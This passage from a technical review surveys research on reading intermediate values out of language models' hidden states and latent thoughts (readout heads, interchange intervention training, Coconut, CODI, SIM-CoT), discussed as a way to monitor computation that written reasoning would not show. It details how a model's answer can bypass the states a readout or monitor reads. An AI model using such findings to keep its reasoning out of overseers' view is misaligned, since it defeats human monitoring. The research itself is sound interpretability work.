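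Grant and colleagues also build a small classifier in which an intervention produces the predicted class, but in one case only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural member of that class. The IIT loss would penalise this route no more than the normal one. To reduce the risk, they add a loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. On a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering interchange accuracy. They used the loss to train only the map that selects what to swap, but it could presumably be added to IIT as well. They caution that smaller differences don't rule out hidden routes.

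Some evidence of separate routes comes from *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to report a number about their own activations, such as the activation of one neuron at a given word, using a linear head on the last layer. The question here is whether the report depends on the neuron it describes, not whether an answer depends on the state that a readout reads.

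Models trained on the neurons' natural values reported them accurately on new text. But when the researchers overwrote a neuron with another value, the models often failed to report the new value, especially for neurons in late layers and at early words. The models had learned to infer the activation from the text, which Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*.

They then overwrote neurons during training and taught the models to report both the new values and the natural ones. Reports of overwritten values became much more accurate, while reports of natural values stayed as accurate or improved slightly. Reports of natural values improved most on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, which is good evidence that the models had come to rely on the neurons themselves. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

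Tang and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time to find which ones carried the values to the report. The heads that mattered for natural values overlapped with those that mattered for overwritten values, but the two sets were not the same. Some heads attended to the relevant word only when the neuron held a very large value. The training may have encouraged this, since the best version drew replacement values from a range ten times as wide as the natural one. IIT copies its states from real runs, so its swaps should be harder to distinguish from natural states, but a model could still handle the two differently.

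### Where the causal model comes from

A readout loss needs only the right intermediate value for each example, while IIT also needs a rule for what the answer would be if that value were different. For the coffee sum, the rule is subtraction. A written solution to a maths word problem supplies the intermediate values, but someone would still have to turn it into a program that can run again with one step changed. There may be no such program for open-ended reasoning, which would severely limit where IIT can replace a readout loss.

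Medicine is one field with detailed causal models. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used IIT to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. The causal model came from a simulator with 13 variables, such as the amounts of glucose in the stomach and insulin in the blood, and each variable had its own module in the network. IIT gave lower errors than standard training at all four times tested, from 30 minutes to two hours after the meal. Splitting the loss by variable also shows which parts of the causal model the network has learned.

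However, all the patients were simulated, and the causal model came from the same simulator. That model was therefore nearly correct by construction, although Esponera and Cinà had removed some of its feedback terms to eliminate loops. They warn that IIT will impose a causal model whether or not the model is correct.

Even a correct causal model may differ from the method a network would have learned on its own. For example, a network that would otherwise subtract £3 four times would learn under IIT to compute the total first. This suits a designer who wants a network whose displayed total can be trusted and corrected, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how existing networks do the sum.

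Some recent work takes the reference behaviour from a network instead of a hand-written program. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining image-and-text classifiers in words, uses an IIT loss to make two networks respond alike to matching swaps. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) gives the learner no causal model, so it has to work out what the parts of a network do from the effects of interventions. This removes the need to know the algorithm in advance, but it also leaves unspecified which state should hold the total, and therefore where to apply a readout.

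## A linear head trained to read every reasoning step

A readout loss needs no causal model, so it is much easier to apply to a language model than interchange intervention training is. Ashuach and colleagues, who study computation that monitoring written text would miss, used one to train ordinary transformers to carry out many steps in their hidden states before producing any text. The loss greatly increased the number of steps the models could do. The researchers then used activation patching to find where two of the models got their answers.

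### Tracing a path backwards

The readout is the step predictor introduced earlier, a single matrix $W$ applied to the last layer. Training with the readout adds its loss to the answer loss with weight $\lambda = 1$, while answer-only training sets $\lambda = 0$. Either way, the finished model runs without the readout.

Their main test of depth is the star graph, in which several branches of equal length leave a start node. The model gets the graph's edges as a shuffled list of number pairs, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one branch, and has to output the first node on that branch. The branches all look alike from the start node, so the model has to work back from the goal. Suppose the correct branch runs from the start node 5 through 8 and 42 to the goal, 17. Tracing back one edge gives 42, and tracing back another gives the answer, 8. The prompt ends with one dot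 per step, and the head has to read 42 from the hidden state at the first dot and 8 from the state at the second.

The task comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which used it to show how ordinary training can go wrong. While learning to write out the whole path, a model sees the correct earlier nodes at each step, so it can find every node after the first by following the only edge out of the previous one. Only the first node requires tracing back from the goal, and the model fails to learn this.

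In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked for only the first node and trained each model on graphs of a single depth. By Ashuach and colleagues' way of counting steps, which gives one fewer than the paper's own, a small transformer learned to trace 2 steps and a fine-tuned GPT-4o learned 4. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, managed 6. By contrast, a model allowed to write its steps down needed only 20 training updates to solve graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead.

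### What the head adds

Ashuach and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B (1.7 and 4 billion parameters). The first two columns of results are for five branches and at most 20,000 training steps. The last column is for three branches and much longer training.

| Model | Steps solved, answer only | Steps solved, with the head | Steps solved, with the head and longer training |
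|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 15 | 31 |

In the shorter runs, a depth counted as solved when the model output the right node on 90% of 200 new graphs. Guessing would be right on 20%. The answer-only runs had the same dots and differed only in having $\lambda$ set to zero, so the gain came from the readout loss changing what the models learned to compute, not from the extra positions.

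The 18 steps may understate the effect, because deeper graphs would need more than the 100 available labels. Five branches of 19 nodes and a start node already use 96. The larger model did slightly worse and was still at chance on 16 steps when its training ended, but each result comes from a single run.

The longer runs introduced the step labels gradually. Qwen3-1.7B solved 30-step graphs with 99.5% accuracy, and Google's Gemma-3-4B solved 31-step graphs with 100%. Qwen3-0.6B got no further than 14 steps. Ashuach and colleagues did not run answer-only training for as long, so these results don't show how much the head increased the number of steps the models could solve.

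Qwen3-1.7B has only 28 layers, so it can't have used a separate layer for each of 30 steps. It must handle some steps together, perhaps by joining neighbouring edges into longer jumps before determining which of them lie on the right branch. The head still returns 30 results, each with at least 80% accuracy, but they follow the order of the labels, which needn't be the order in which the network computed them.

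### Why a discarded head can change the method

Step labels probably help because answer-only training gives so little guidance. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, models first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is no better than guessing among the branches. Some then found the full method, while others stayed at chance. A model that can trace three edges of a five-edge path gets credit for them only if the steps are labelled. The earlier proof about parity relies on the same advantage.

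The effect also appears in arithmetic. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% of the products right. It learned the digits at the two ends of the product but not those in the middle, which depend on many smaller products. They then added linear readouts that had to predict the total of each column, including the carry. In 12 × 34, for example, the tens column adds up to 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. Accuracy rose to 99%. A 12-layer model without the readouts still got fewer than 1% right.

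Bai and colleagues' readouts are better placed than the step predictor. They take the output of two attention heads at the position where the model is about to produce the digit, so a feed-forward block above those heads can still turn the total directly into that digit. However, Bai and colleagues examined this model only through its attention patterns, which suggest that it gathers the right pairs of digits, but not that the answer depends on the number in the readout.

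In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how a head can influence a network that later runs without it. They trained transformers with extra output heads that predict tokens further ahead, then used only the ordinary next-token head after training. On star graphs with two branches, transformers trained with one extra head reached 100% accuracy, while those trained only on next-token prediction stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of training data.

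The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest such graph, where the path is just start, middle and goal. The extra head has to predict the goal, which is trivial because the goal is already in the prompt. But training it to do so gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node that points to the goal. Under next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled and neither layer learns its step.

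Training on problems of varying difficulty can provide such guidance without step labels. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs, learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models with latent thoughts on progressively harder problems, using only the answers as labels. On parity, graph and addition tasks, these models matched or outperformed models that were also trained on labels for the intermediate steps. So a network can learn to carry out a long hidden computation without having a readout attached to it, and its steps may then be much harder to decode.

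### Two tasks and two routes to the answer

The patching experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a 32-layer model, on two other tasks with five steps each. In the *loan task*, a credit report lists a loan's sales between lenders in shuffled order, and the decision depends on who holds the loan after five sales. In the *code task*, a C file keeps five configurations in named fields, and five function calls move them between fields. The model has to name the field where a particular configuration ends up.

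Models trained only on the answer stayed at chance on both tasks. With the head, the loan model was right on all 252 test cases and the code model on 99.2%. The head read the last six positions of the prompt, which covered the five steps and the final result.

For the patching, Ashuach and colleagues paired inputs that differed in one step. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states of one part of the prompt with those from the other input, and counted how often the model switched to the other input's answer.

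| | Loan task | Code task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the head on each step | 100% | 98% to 100% |
| Last layer at which the line for steps 1 to 5 clearly matters | 14, 15, 19, 19, 23 | 19, 22, 25, 29, 30 |
| Answers changed by patching where the head reads | at least 88%, from one position at layers 19 to 28 | at most 6%, from all positions together |
| Where the answer comes from | that one position | the line with the last call |

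A line "clearly matters" here if patching it changes at least 20% of the answers. In both models, the lines stop mattering in roughly the order of the steps, as expected if each model follows the sales or calls in sequence.

In the loan task, the decision depends mainly on the position of a marker that opens the model's written text. The result of the last sale reaches this position between layers 24 and 28, and the position just before the decision copies it in the last two layers. Patching any other token at the end of the prompt changed at most 9% of decisions. Even in this model, then, most of the positions that the head reads have little influence on the answer, including most of those that provide its readings for the earlier sales.

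The code model instead gathers the results of the earlier calls on the line with the last call. When the two files differed in an earlier call, patching that line at layer 30 changed 69% to 85% of the answers. The model copies the field from there just before naming it. The positions the head reads also contain the right fields, but the answer barely depends on them.

The layout of the two inputs may explain this difference. A position in a transformer can attend only to earlier positions. The code file lists its calls in the order they run, so the line with the last call comes after everything needed to work out the final field. The loan report is shuffled, so the line for the fifth sale may come before the line for the second. Only a position after the whole report is sure to have access to every sale.

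A further experiment on the loan model supports this explanation. The third and fourth sales stop mattering at the same layer because the model handles them together. Whichever of the two lines comes later in the report copies the sale from the earlier one, and the marker position then reads both sales from the later line. Ashuach and colleagues tested this on 298 applications that the model should approve. When they kept only the attention links this account predicts for the two lines, the model still approved 98%. When they blocked only those links, it approved 29%, close to the 25% it approved with no attention to the two lines. The order of the lines evidently affects where the model combines its steps. These results also mean that the head reports the third and fourth results separately although the model fetched them together.

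### What the code model's readout shows

Both models do very well on the first claim inside "faithful", that the readout gives the right value. But the models almost never make mistakes, so there is little evidence about whether the head would show the model's wrong value or the correct one if the model lost track of a configuration and named the wrong field.

The code task also gives good evidence for the second claim, that the model computes the value and uses it. The lines for the calls lose their influence in order, and the last line carries the combined result. The evidence for each step is less direct, since nobody replaced, say, the field after the third call and checked whether the model applied the last two calls to the new field.

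The third claim fails. The head decodes values that the code model computes on the way to its answer, but the answer does not depend on the states the head reads. The code model is therefore a real example of network C, whose readout used one copy of $v$ while the answer used another.

By a strict standard, the third claim also fails in the loan task. The head reads the last layer, and a last-layer state inside the prompt cannot affect a later position, so editing the vector that the head reads would not change the decision. The influence that Ashuach and colleagues measured comes from layers 19 to 28 at the same position, and editing the final result at one of those layers would change the decision. The head therefore reads a state computed from the one that influences the decision. That state is still closer to the working value than anything the head reads in the code task.

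This also limits how precisely anyone can test the readout. The patches replaced whole states, so they don't show whether the decision depends on the directions that $W$ reads. Swapping only those directions at the last layer can't change the answer, because nothing at that layer reaches it. A researcher could swap them at layer 24 instead, but $W$ was trained on the last layer, and the same directions may not encode the lender's name at layer 24.

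Idle states needn't be a serious problem for someone who only wants to monitor the code model, but it matters how the values get into those states. If the model works out each field once and then copies it to the head's positions, the head should stay accurate whenever the working value changes, even on unfamiliar files. If the model traces the calls twice, the two results could disagree. It would help distinguish these cases to change the value on the line with the last call and check whether the head's output changes too, but Ashuach and colleagues report no such test.

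The contrast between the tasks also rests on very little data. Each task has only one trained model, so another run on the code task might have used the head's positions. Both tasks are synthetic. The code analysis covers only 139 of the 252 test files, those in which the model's text first names the field it goes on to use and the name is a single token. Nobody has patched the star-graph models, so we don't know whether their answers depend on the dots. Their edges are shuffled like the loan report, which suggests that the useful states come after the list, but the answer position could also collect the result without going through the dots.

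### How idle states can still help

Labels on idle states probably taught the code model what answer-only training could not because the readout loss and the answer loss share the lower layers. To satisfy the head, the final prompt positions have to obtain the result of every call. The gradient of the readout loss passes from those positions, through attention, to the lines of the file, and trains those lines to hold and pass on intermediate results. Once they do, the position that names the field can get the answer from them directly. The head's positions would then have been useful only during training. Patching the model at several points in training could test this explanation.

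In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on a larger scale in a recommendation system. They attached a module to a language model, and during training the module produced a series of latent reasoning states. A loss on each state required the model's own prediction head to recover the first token of the item it should recommend. After training, they could remove the module without losing accuracy, and the model's recommendations were 4% to 5% better in relative terms than those of a model trained on written reasoning. Supervising the states had therefore helped by changing the rest of the model. But every state had the same target, so the parallel is weaker for labels that differ from step to step.

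Intermediate results are much more likely to affect what follows when they are fed back into the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned language models to write down the current state of a small system after each of a series of moves. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the model's hidden state at the position of the written token, using only 16 of 3,584 directions, and left the text unchanged. If the model computes from the hidden value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases with one set of rules and 91% with another, compared with about 2% after edits in the same number of random directions. Changing the next move also changed the result in accordance with the rules.

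Shih and colleagues come close to the test that the step predictor still lacks, because they change one value in a few directions and predict the next result. They made the edit at layer 12, low enough for later positions to use it. In one of the two systems, blocking a single attention link from the current state to the next removed 94% of the effect. They gave the model a correct written record up to the edit, which makes the state easier to locate than in a purely hidden computation. Latent thoughts also go back into the network, so a step label on one of them applies to a state that can affect the answer.

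## Coconut and CODI: latent thoughts with no readout loss

The step predictor of Ashuach and colleagues labels states that the answer may never use. Coconut and CODI, two methods for reasoning with latent thoughts, instead feed their thoughts back into the network, but no term in the loss specifies what a thought should contain. Any readable values in these thoughts therefore appeared without a readout loss. The two methods also let us test whether placing a state on the path to the answer is enough to make a model use it.

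### How step labels get in indirectly

Coconut begins with a model that writes out its reasoning. Hao and colleagues then train it in stages. Each stage replaces the first remaining written step with latent thoughts, two per step for maths problems. For the coffee sum, the model would first learn to write "4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8". In the next stage, two latent thoughts would replace "4 × 3 = 12", and the model would continue with "20 − 12 = 8". By the end, it would produce only latent thoughts and then the answer.

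The loss covers the remaining text and skips the thoughts, so training favours a thought only if it makes later text easier to predict. Hao and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't encourage a thought to compress the step it replaced. But the next written step often contains the missing result, as "20 − 12" does here, and the model can either take that 12 from the thoughts or work it out again from the question.

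Variants of Coconut on GPT-2 show how much the stages and the thoughts each contribute. The tasks include GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and ProsQA, in which the model has to follow links such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" through a graph to the right category.

| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
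| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| The stages, with no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| The stages, with learned placeholder tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On the graph problems, the training stages account for nearly all of the gain, and feeding hidden states back adds almost nothing. On the maths problems, feeding them back adds about 10 points over using placeholders. Without the stages, Coconut does no better than a model trained only on answers, so being on the path to the answer was not enough to make the thoughts useful.

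Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages and trained one model in two roles. As teacher, it reads the question, writes the reasoning and gives the answer. As student, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. Both roles have an ordinary loss on the text they produce, and a third loss pulls the student towards the teacher at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:":

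$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\,\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of layers, $h^l$ is the hidden state at the colon in layer $l$, and sg stops the gradient, so the loss trains only the student. The loss gives a target to the hidden state at the colon, from which the model is about to answer. It covers the whole vector, so it constrains the directions that a readout loss would leave free there. The thoughts before the colon have no target, and the student could in principle match the teacher by working from the question alone.

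Shen and colleagues also omit the last written step from the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher had already written "20 − 12 = 8", its state at the colon could copy the 8. Without that step, the state has to reflect the 12 and the subtraction. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the distillation loss lowered it to 24.5%.

### What the early studies read into the thoughts

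Hao and colleagues examined Coconut by making it switch back to text after a chosen number of thoughts. In one graph problem, the search starts from Alex, who belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability for the next category, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". They interpreted this as breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several branches open and drops the bad ones later. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread more widely after the first thought than after the second.

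CODI's thoughts looked more like a scratchpad. When Shen and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to each thought, as the logit lens does, they often found the problem's intermediate results, separated by thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful. On problems that the model answered correctly, the reference results appeared among the top five tokens 97.1% of the time for one-step problems, 83.9% for two-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found a similar layout in a model that solved three-step problems, with the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six thoughts.

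The thoughts probably contribute more than the decoded numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out only the results that CODI's thoughts decode to, it reached 34.0%, compared with 43.7% for CODI. A larger gap in the evidence is that it covers only correct answers, which leaves out the problems where the model may have used a wrong value. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined both correct and wrong answers. Where latent thoughts were necessary, it could decode the reference reasoning for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers. Its method for finding and verifying a trace without the reference solution succeeded for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. A monitor would therefore learn the least from the thoughts when the model was wrong, although failure to find a trace could itself be a warning.

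### One value in six places

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested CODI on a task where every intermediate value is known. They trained a small transformer with three layers and six latent thoughts to apply

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\cdot x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

to a list of inputs. With the inputs 6, 9 and 3, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5 after subtracting 50, and the second gives 5 × 3 + 1 = 16. The model has to answer 16, and the question is what happens to the 5.

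The intermediate value $s_2$ is highly decodable by the usual standard. A linear probe recovers it almost perfectly at all six thoughts and at the marker that opens the latent reasoning. The logit lens assigns it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the thought.

Patching gives a much narrower result. Liang and Pan changed the second input so that the model got the wrong intermediate value, then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the start marker after the second layer recovered every correct answer. Restoring it at the first thought recovered about 80% and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers, while restoring it at later thoughts recovered none.

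They also ran something close to an interchange intervention, pairing lists with the same last input but different intermediate values and swapping states between them. Separately, they blocked the answer position from attending to the latent region, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%, and then unblocked one position at a time.

| Position | Answers that switch to the donor's after a swap there | Accuracy when the answer can attend only to that position |
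|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | not reported; about half of answers change | 94% |
| Thought 4 | not reported | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

(In the last column, the rest of the input stays visible.)

The two columns differ for the start marker and for thoughts 3 and 4 because they measure different things. Swapping the state at the start marker also changes every later thought, so the swap works even though the answer position can't get the value directly from the marker. The model seems to compute $s_2$ at the marker and pass it on, and the answer position then reads it from the first four thoughts. Swapping only thought 3 has less effect because thoughts 1 and 2 still hold the old value, and the answer position can read those too. When thought 3 is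 the only one left visible, its copy of the value is enough.

So swapping a copy at one position can understate its role when there are other copies. Swapping all the copies together, or blocking the others as Liang and Pan did, avoids this problem. But thoughts 5 and 6 appear to have little effect on the answer in either test, even though a probe reads them as well as it reads the others. A readout attached to thought 6 would show the right value, but the answer would barely depend on the state it was read from. This is nearly the situation of network C, despite the feedback.

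The swaps alone don't show that the thoughts carry $s_2$. Since the paired lists share their last input, a thought that already held the finished answer would produce the same switch. Liang and Pan ruled this out by changing the last input instead. Restoring the thoughts then recovered no answers, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered all of them. The last input therefore reaches the answer without passing through the thoughts, and the model combines it with $s_2$ only at the end. For two steps, this is good evidence for the second claim in "faithful", and for the third claim at the early thoughts.

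Influence also skips over thoughts in models trained on ordinary maths problems. Li and colleagues set one thought to zero and measured how much the answer decoded at each later thought changed. In models that write their reasoning, a step mostly affected the next step, but in Coconut and CODI the effects often skipped the next thought. In Coconut, they often went straight from an early thought to the last.

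### Longer problems leave only the last values readable

On three-step problems, most of Liang and Pan's models still computed both intermediate values in order, though in some runs only the later one was decodable. On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were decodable. In a five-step problem, for instance, $s_4$ was decodable in the early thoughts and $s_5$ towards the end. The pattern was the same with 31 steps, and it changed little when they varied the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7.

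They attribute this to the arithmetic, because multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different values. After multiplying by 25, for example, the next state is either 1 or 26, depending only on whether the previous state was even or odd. About 59% of the possible inputs share a factor with 50, so the task repeatedly discards information about earlier states. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step discards information, and even the last intermediate value stopped being decodable. CODI's accuracy over all lengths was 9% there, compared with 44% for modulus 50. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both. In a second task, which used arbitrary lookup tables instead of multiplication, the late value also stopped being decodable on long problems when every table was reversible.

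This explanation is probably right in outline, but it doesn't show why the earlier values can't be decoded with modulus 50. Of the 29 inputs that erase information, 20 share only a factor of 2 with 50, and those erase only whether the state was odd or even. The state's remainder after dividing by 25 can still be recovered after any step whose input isn't a multiple of 5, which is 40 of the 49 inputs. How much a step erases seems to matter more than how often steps erase something. Modulus 46 has a larger share of inputs that erase information than modulus 45 (51% against 45%), but nearly all of them erase only whether the state was odd or even. CODI scored 17% on modulus 46 and 67% on modulus 45.

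A model that gets $s_n$ right on a long problem must therefore have combined several earlier inputs. It may do so without forming the separate values, much as the star-graph models of Ashuach and colleagues must have handled several edges at once. Or it may hold those values in a form that neither linear probes nor the lens can read. The patching results are consistent with both possibilities. When Liang and Pan changed an early input, restoring certain thoughts recovered some of the answers, and it recovered more when the changed input came later.

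Their experiments with the losses are more directly relevant to readouts. On 31-step problems, they could still decode the last intermediate value after removing the distillation loss, but not after removing the teacher's loss as well. The teacher's loss isn't applied to the thoughts, but it trains the same weights to produce the intermediate values as text, and the logit lens decodes the thoughts with the same matrix used to produce that text. So CODI has no readout loss, but it is trained on step labels, which apparently determine what a readout finds.

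Values can also become decodable without step labels, but less reliably. A three-layer transformer trained only on the answers, with no latent thoughts, computed each intermediate value at the next input, where the lens could read it. In a five-layer version, hardly any of these values were decodable.

### The same signs in models without feedback

A readable pattern is evidence for a mechanism only if models without the mechanism lack the pattern. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared Coconut and CODI with several controls on GPT-2. The most informative control was trained through Coconut's stages but had learned placeholder tokens in the thought positions, so no hidden state was fed back. Another kept the feedback but disrupted the order of the stages by drawing a different stage 30% of the time. They also included the original GPT-2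 and a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning, with thought positions forced in.

To test for the supposed search, they measured how much probability the model gave to the candidates at each depth of the graph as the number of thoughts grew. Coconut gave more and more probability to categories on the way to the target, as Hao and colleagues had described. The placeholder model did the same. The model with mixed stages had the feedback, but it started well and got worse with depth. The pattern therefore follows the training stages, not the feedback that was supposed to produce it.

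The scratchpad interpretation was no better supported. The placeholder model's thought positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did, yet it solved 26.4% of the maths problems and CODI solved 41.8%. Coconut, the mixed-stage model and the model trained on written reasoning all showed some of CODI's alternation between results and filler. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the steps declined quickly after the first few. CODI's regular alternation disappeared when Aswal and colleagues repeated the work on the larger Llama 3.2 1B.

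These controls undermine the inference from pattern to mechanism, but they don't show that the model doesn't use the decoded values. Placeholder positions can carry intermediate results to the answer without feedback, as the filler dots in DeepSeek V3 did. Testing whether Coconut uses what its thoughts contain requires changing the thoughts and checking whether the answer changes.

### Ignored thoughts or a backup route

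Aswal and colleagues began by removing all the thoughts at test time.

| Model (GPT-2) | Graph problems | Thoughts removed | Maths problems | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut doesn't need its thoughts on the graph problems. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* likewise found that latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answers to logic problems without them. On the maths problems, removing the thoughts cuts accuracy sharply, to 7.7%. That is less than half of what Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained only on answers, so some of the fall must come from putting the model in a format it can no longer handle, and the rest from losing the information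 in the thoughts.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut's thoughts are little more than placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning directly. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Coconut and swapped the thoughts between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0% for Llama 3 8B, and the largest fall in any model was 3.4 points. When they swapped written reasoning in the same way, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points.

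Swapping the thoughts is better evidence for this than removing them, because the model still has normal-looking thoughts. But the models had learned latent reasoning on a logic dataset and were then tested on questions that depend mostly on recalling facts, so there may have been little for the thoughts to compute. Between 8% and 23% of the answers did change. The result is much stronger evidence about Coconut on MMLU than about Coconut on arithmetic.

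Aswal and colleagues object that a model can still perform well after its latent thoughts are removed even if it normally uses them, because a backup route of the kind McGrath and colleagues found may take over.

The mixed-stage model looks like a real case of this. It does better on the maths problems without thoughts than with them, so by the removal test the thoughts hurt its performance. Aswal and colleagues ran it on the wrong question and restored only the thoughts from the right one. This moved its output back towards the right answer more than restoring any other part did, including the whole prompt, so the thoughts were influencing the answer when they were present. The backup may be written reasoning. The mixed stages kept training the model to write out its steps, and it scores 39.1% without thoughts, close to the 41.9% scored by the model trained to write out its steps.

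For the graph problems, the backup argument is much weaker. The same experiment found essentially no recovery from restoring the thoughts in any of the models, while restoring the prompt worked well. The experiment removed no route, so there was nothing for a backup to replace. Aswal and colleagues still call the use of thoughts graded, citing small effects in individual attention outputs and a test that amplified the directions of each thought that most affect the loss. Strong amplification, up to 100 times, changed the answers of Coconut and the placeholder model more often than amplifying random directions did. This shows that the thoughts are connected to the answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer depends on them at their normal size, and deleting the same directions had no effect on accuracy. On these problems, Zhang and colleagues' description seems close to correct, which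 also fits the tiny benefit that Hao and colleagues got from feedback.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that latent thoughts are a steerable record of the reasoning. In their Coconut-style models, small edits to an early thought changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers, about twice the 10.7% that changed when they removed every thought. But they chose the edits to favour the correct answer, in one version by following its gradient. Edits found that way can work through directions the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed for patching.

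Chang and colleagues also transplanted whole sequences of latent thoughts between problems. Only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they transplanted written reasoning. They still describe this as successful transfer of a plan, because the answer shifted towards the donor's in 48.3% of cases. If that figure counts any shift in probability, an irrelevant change would produce about the same result. The transplant is the most similar of their tests to an interchange intervention, and its result is closer to what Zhang and colleagues found than to the conclusion Chang and colleagues drew.

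The studies disagree less when they are sorted by task. Thoughts matter where the model needs extra serial computation and can't easily get the answer from the prompt, as in Liang and Pan's two-step arithmetic or on GSM8k. Li and colleagues found the same division when they stopped the latent reasoning early. On commonsense questions, the models could give most of their eventual correct answers after the first few thoughts, whereas on GSM8k several models were still improving at the sixth. Even on maths, the effect of the thoughts depends on the model. In the Llama version of Coconut, restoring all the thoughts had a negligible effect, although removing them cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%.

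In the experiments on word problems, no one changed a single intermediate value and predicted the new answer, as Liang and Pan did with swaps on their small synthetic task. So for GSM8k, where decoding works well and removal hurts performance, there is still no direct test of whether the model uses the number the lens shows. Aswal and colleagues also examined only fully trained models, which leaves open how use and readability develop during training.

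Some researchers think stronger supervision of the thoughts would stop models from taking shortcuts. Aswal and colleagues reply that making a model depend more on its thoughts wouldn't by itself show that the thoughts carry out the reasoning they appear to contain.

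## SIM-CoT, CoLaR and visual latents: latent thoughts trained to match a target

Unlike Coconut and CODI, some latent reasoning methods give each thought its own target. These thoughts are labeled, like the states that Ashuach and colleagues' step predictor reads, but they also have a path to the answer, which most of those states lacked. A label and a path may not be enough to make these models resemble XOR network A, whose answer depends on the state the readout reads. The answer position can still attend to the question, so the models could instead resemble network B.

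### A decoder that writes out each thought

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure in Coconut. GPT-2 got better at school maths problems as the researchers added latent thoughts, but with five thoughts training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In a failed model the thoughts were nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful model with the same number of thoughts. The failed model's thoughts decoded mostly to numbers and rarely to operators. Wei and colleagues blamed the lack of a training signal for individual steps.

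Their remedy is a second language model, the decoder, with the same architecture as the main one. It receives a single thought $z_k$ and has to write out step $k$ of the reference solution, whose tokens are $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}$ and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi\big(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t}\big)$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the probability the decoder gives to the correct token, and $y_{k,<t}$ are the earlier tokens of the same step. The gradient passes through the decoder into the thought and then into the main model, which is also trained on the usual answer loss. Wei and colleagues discard the decoder after training.

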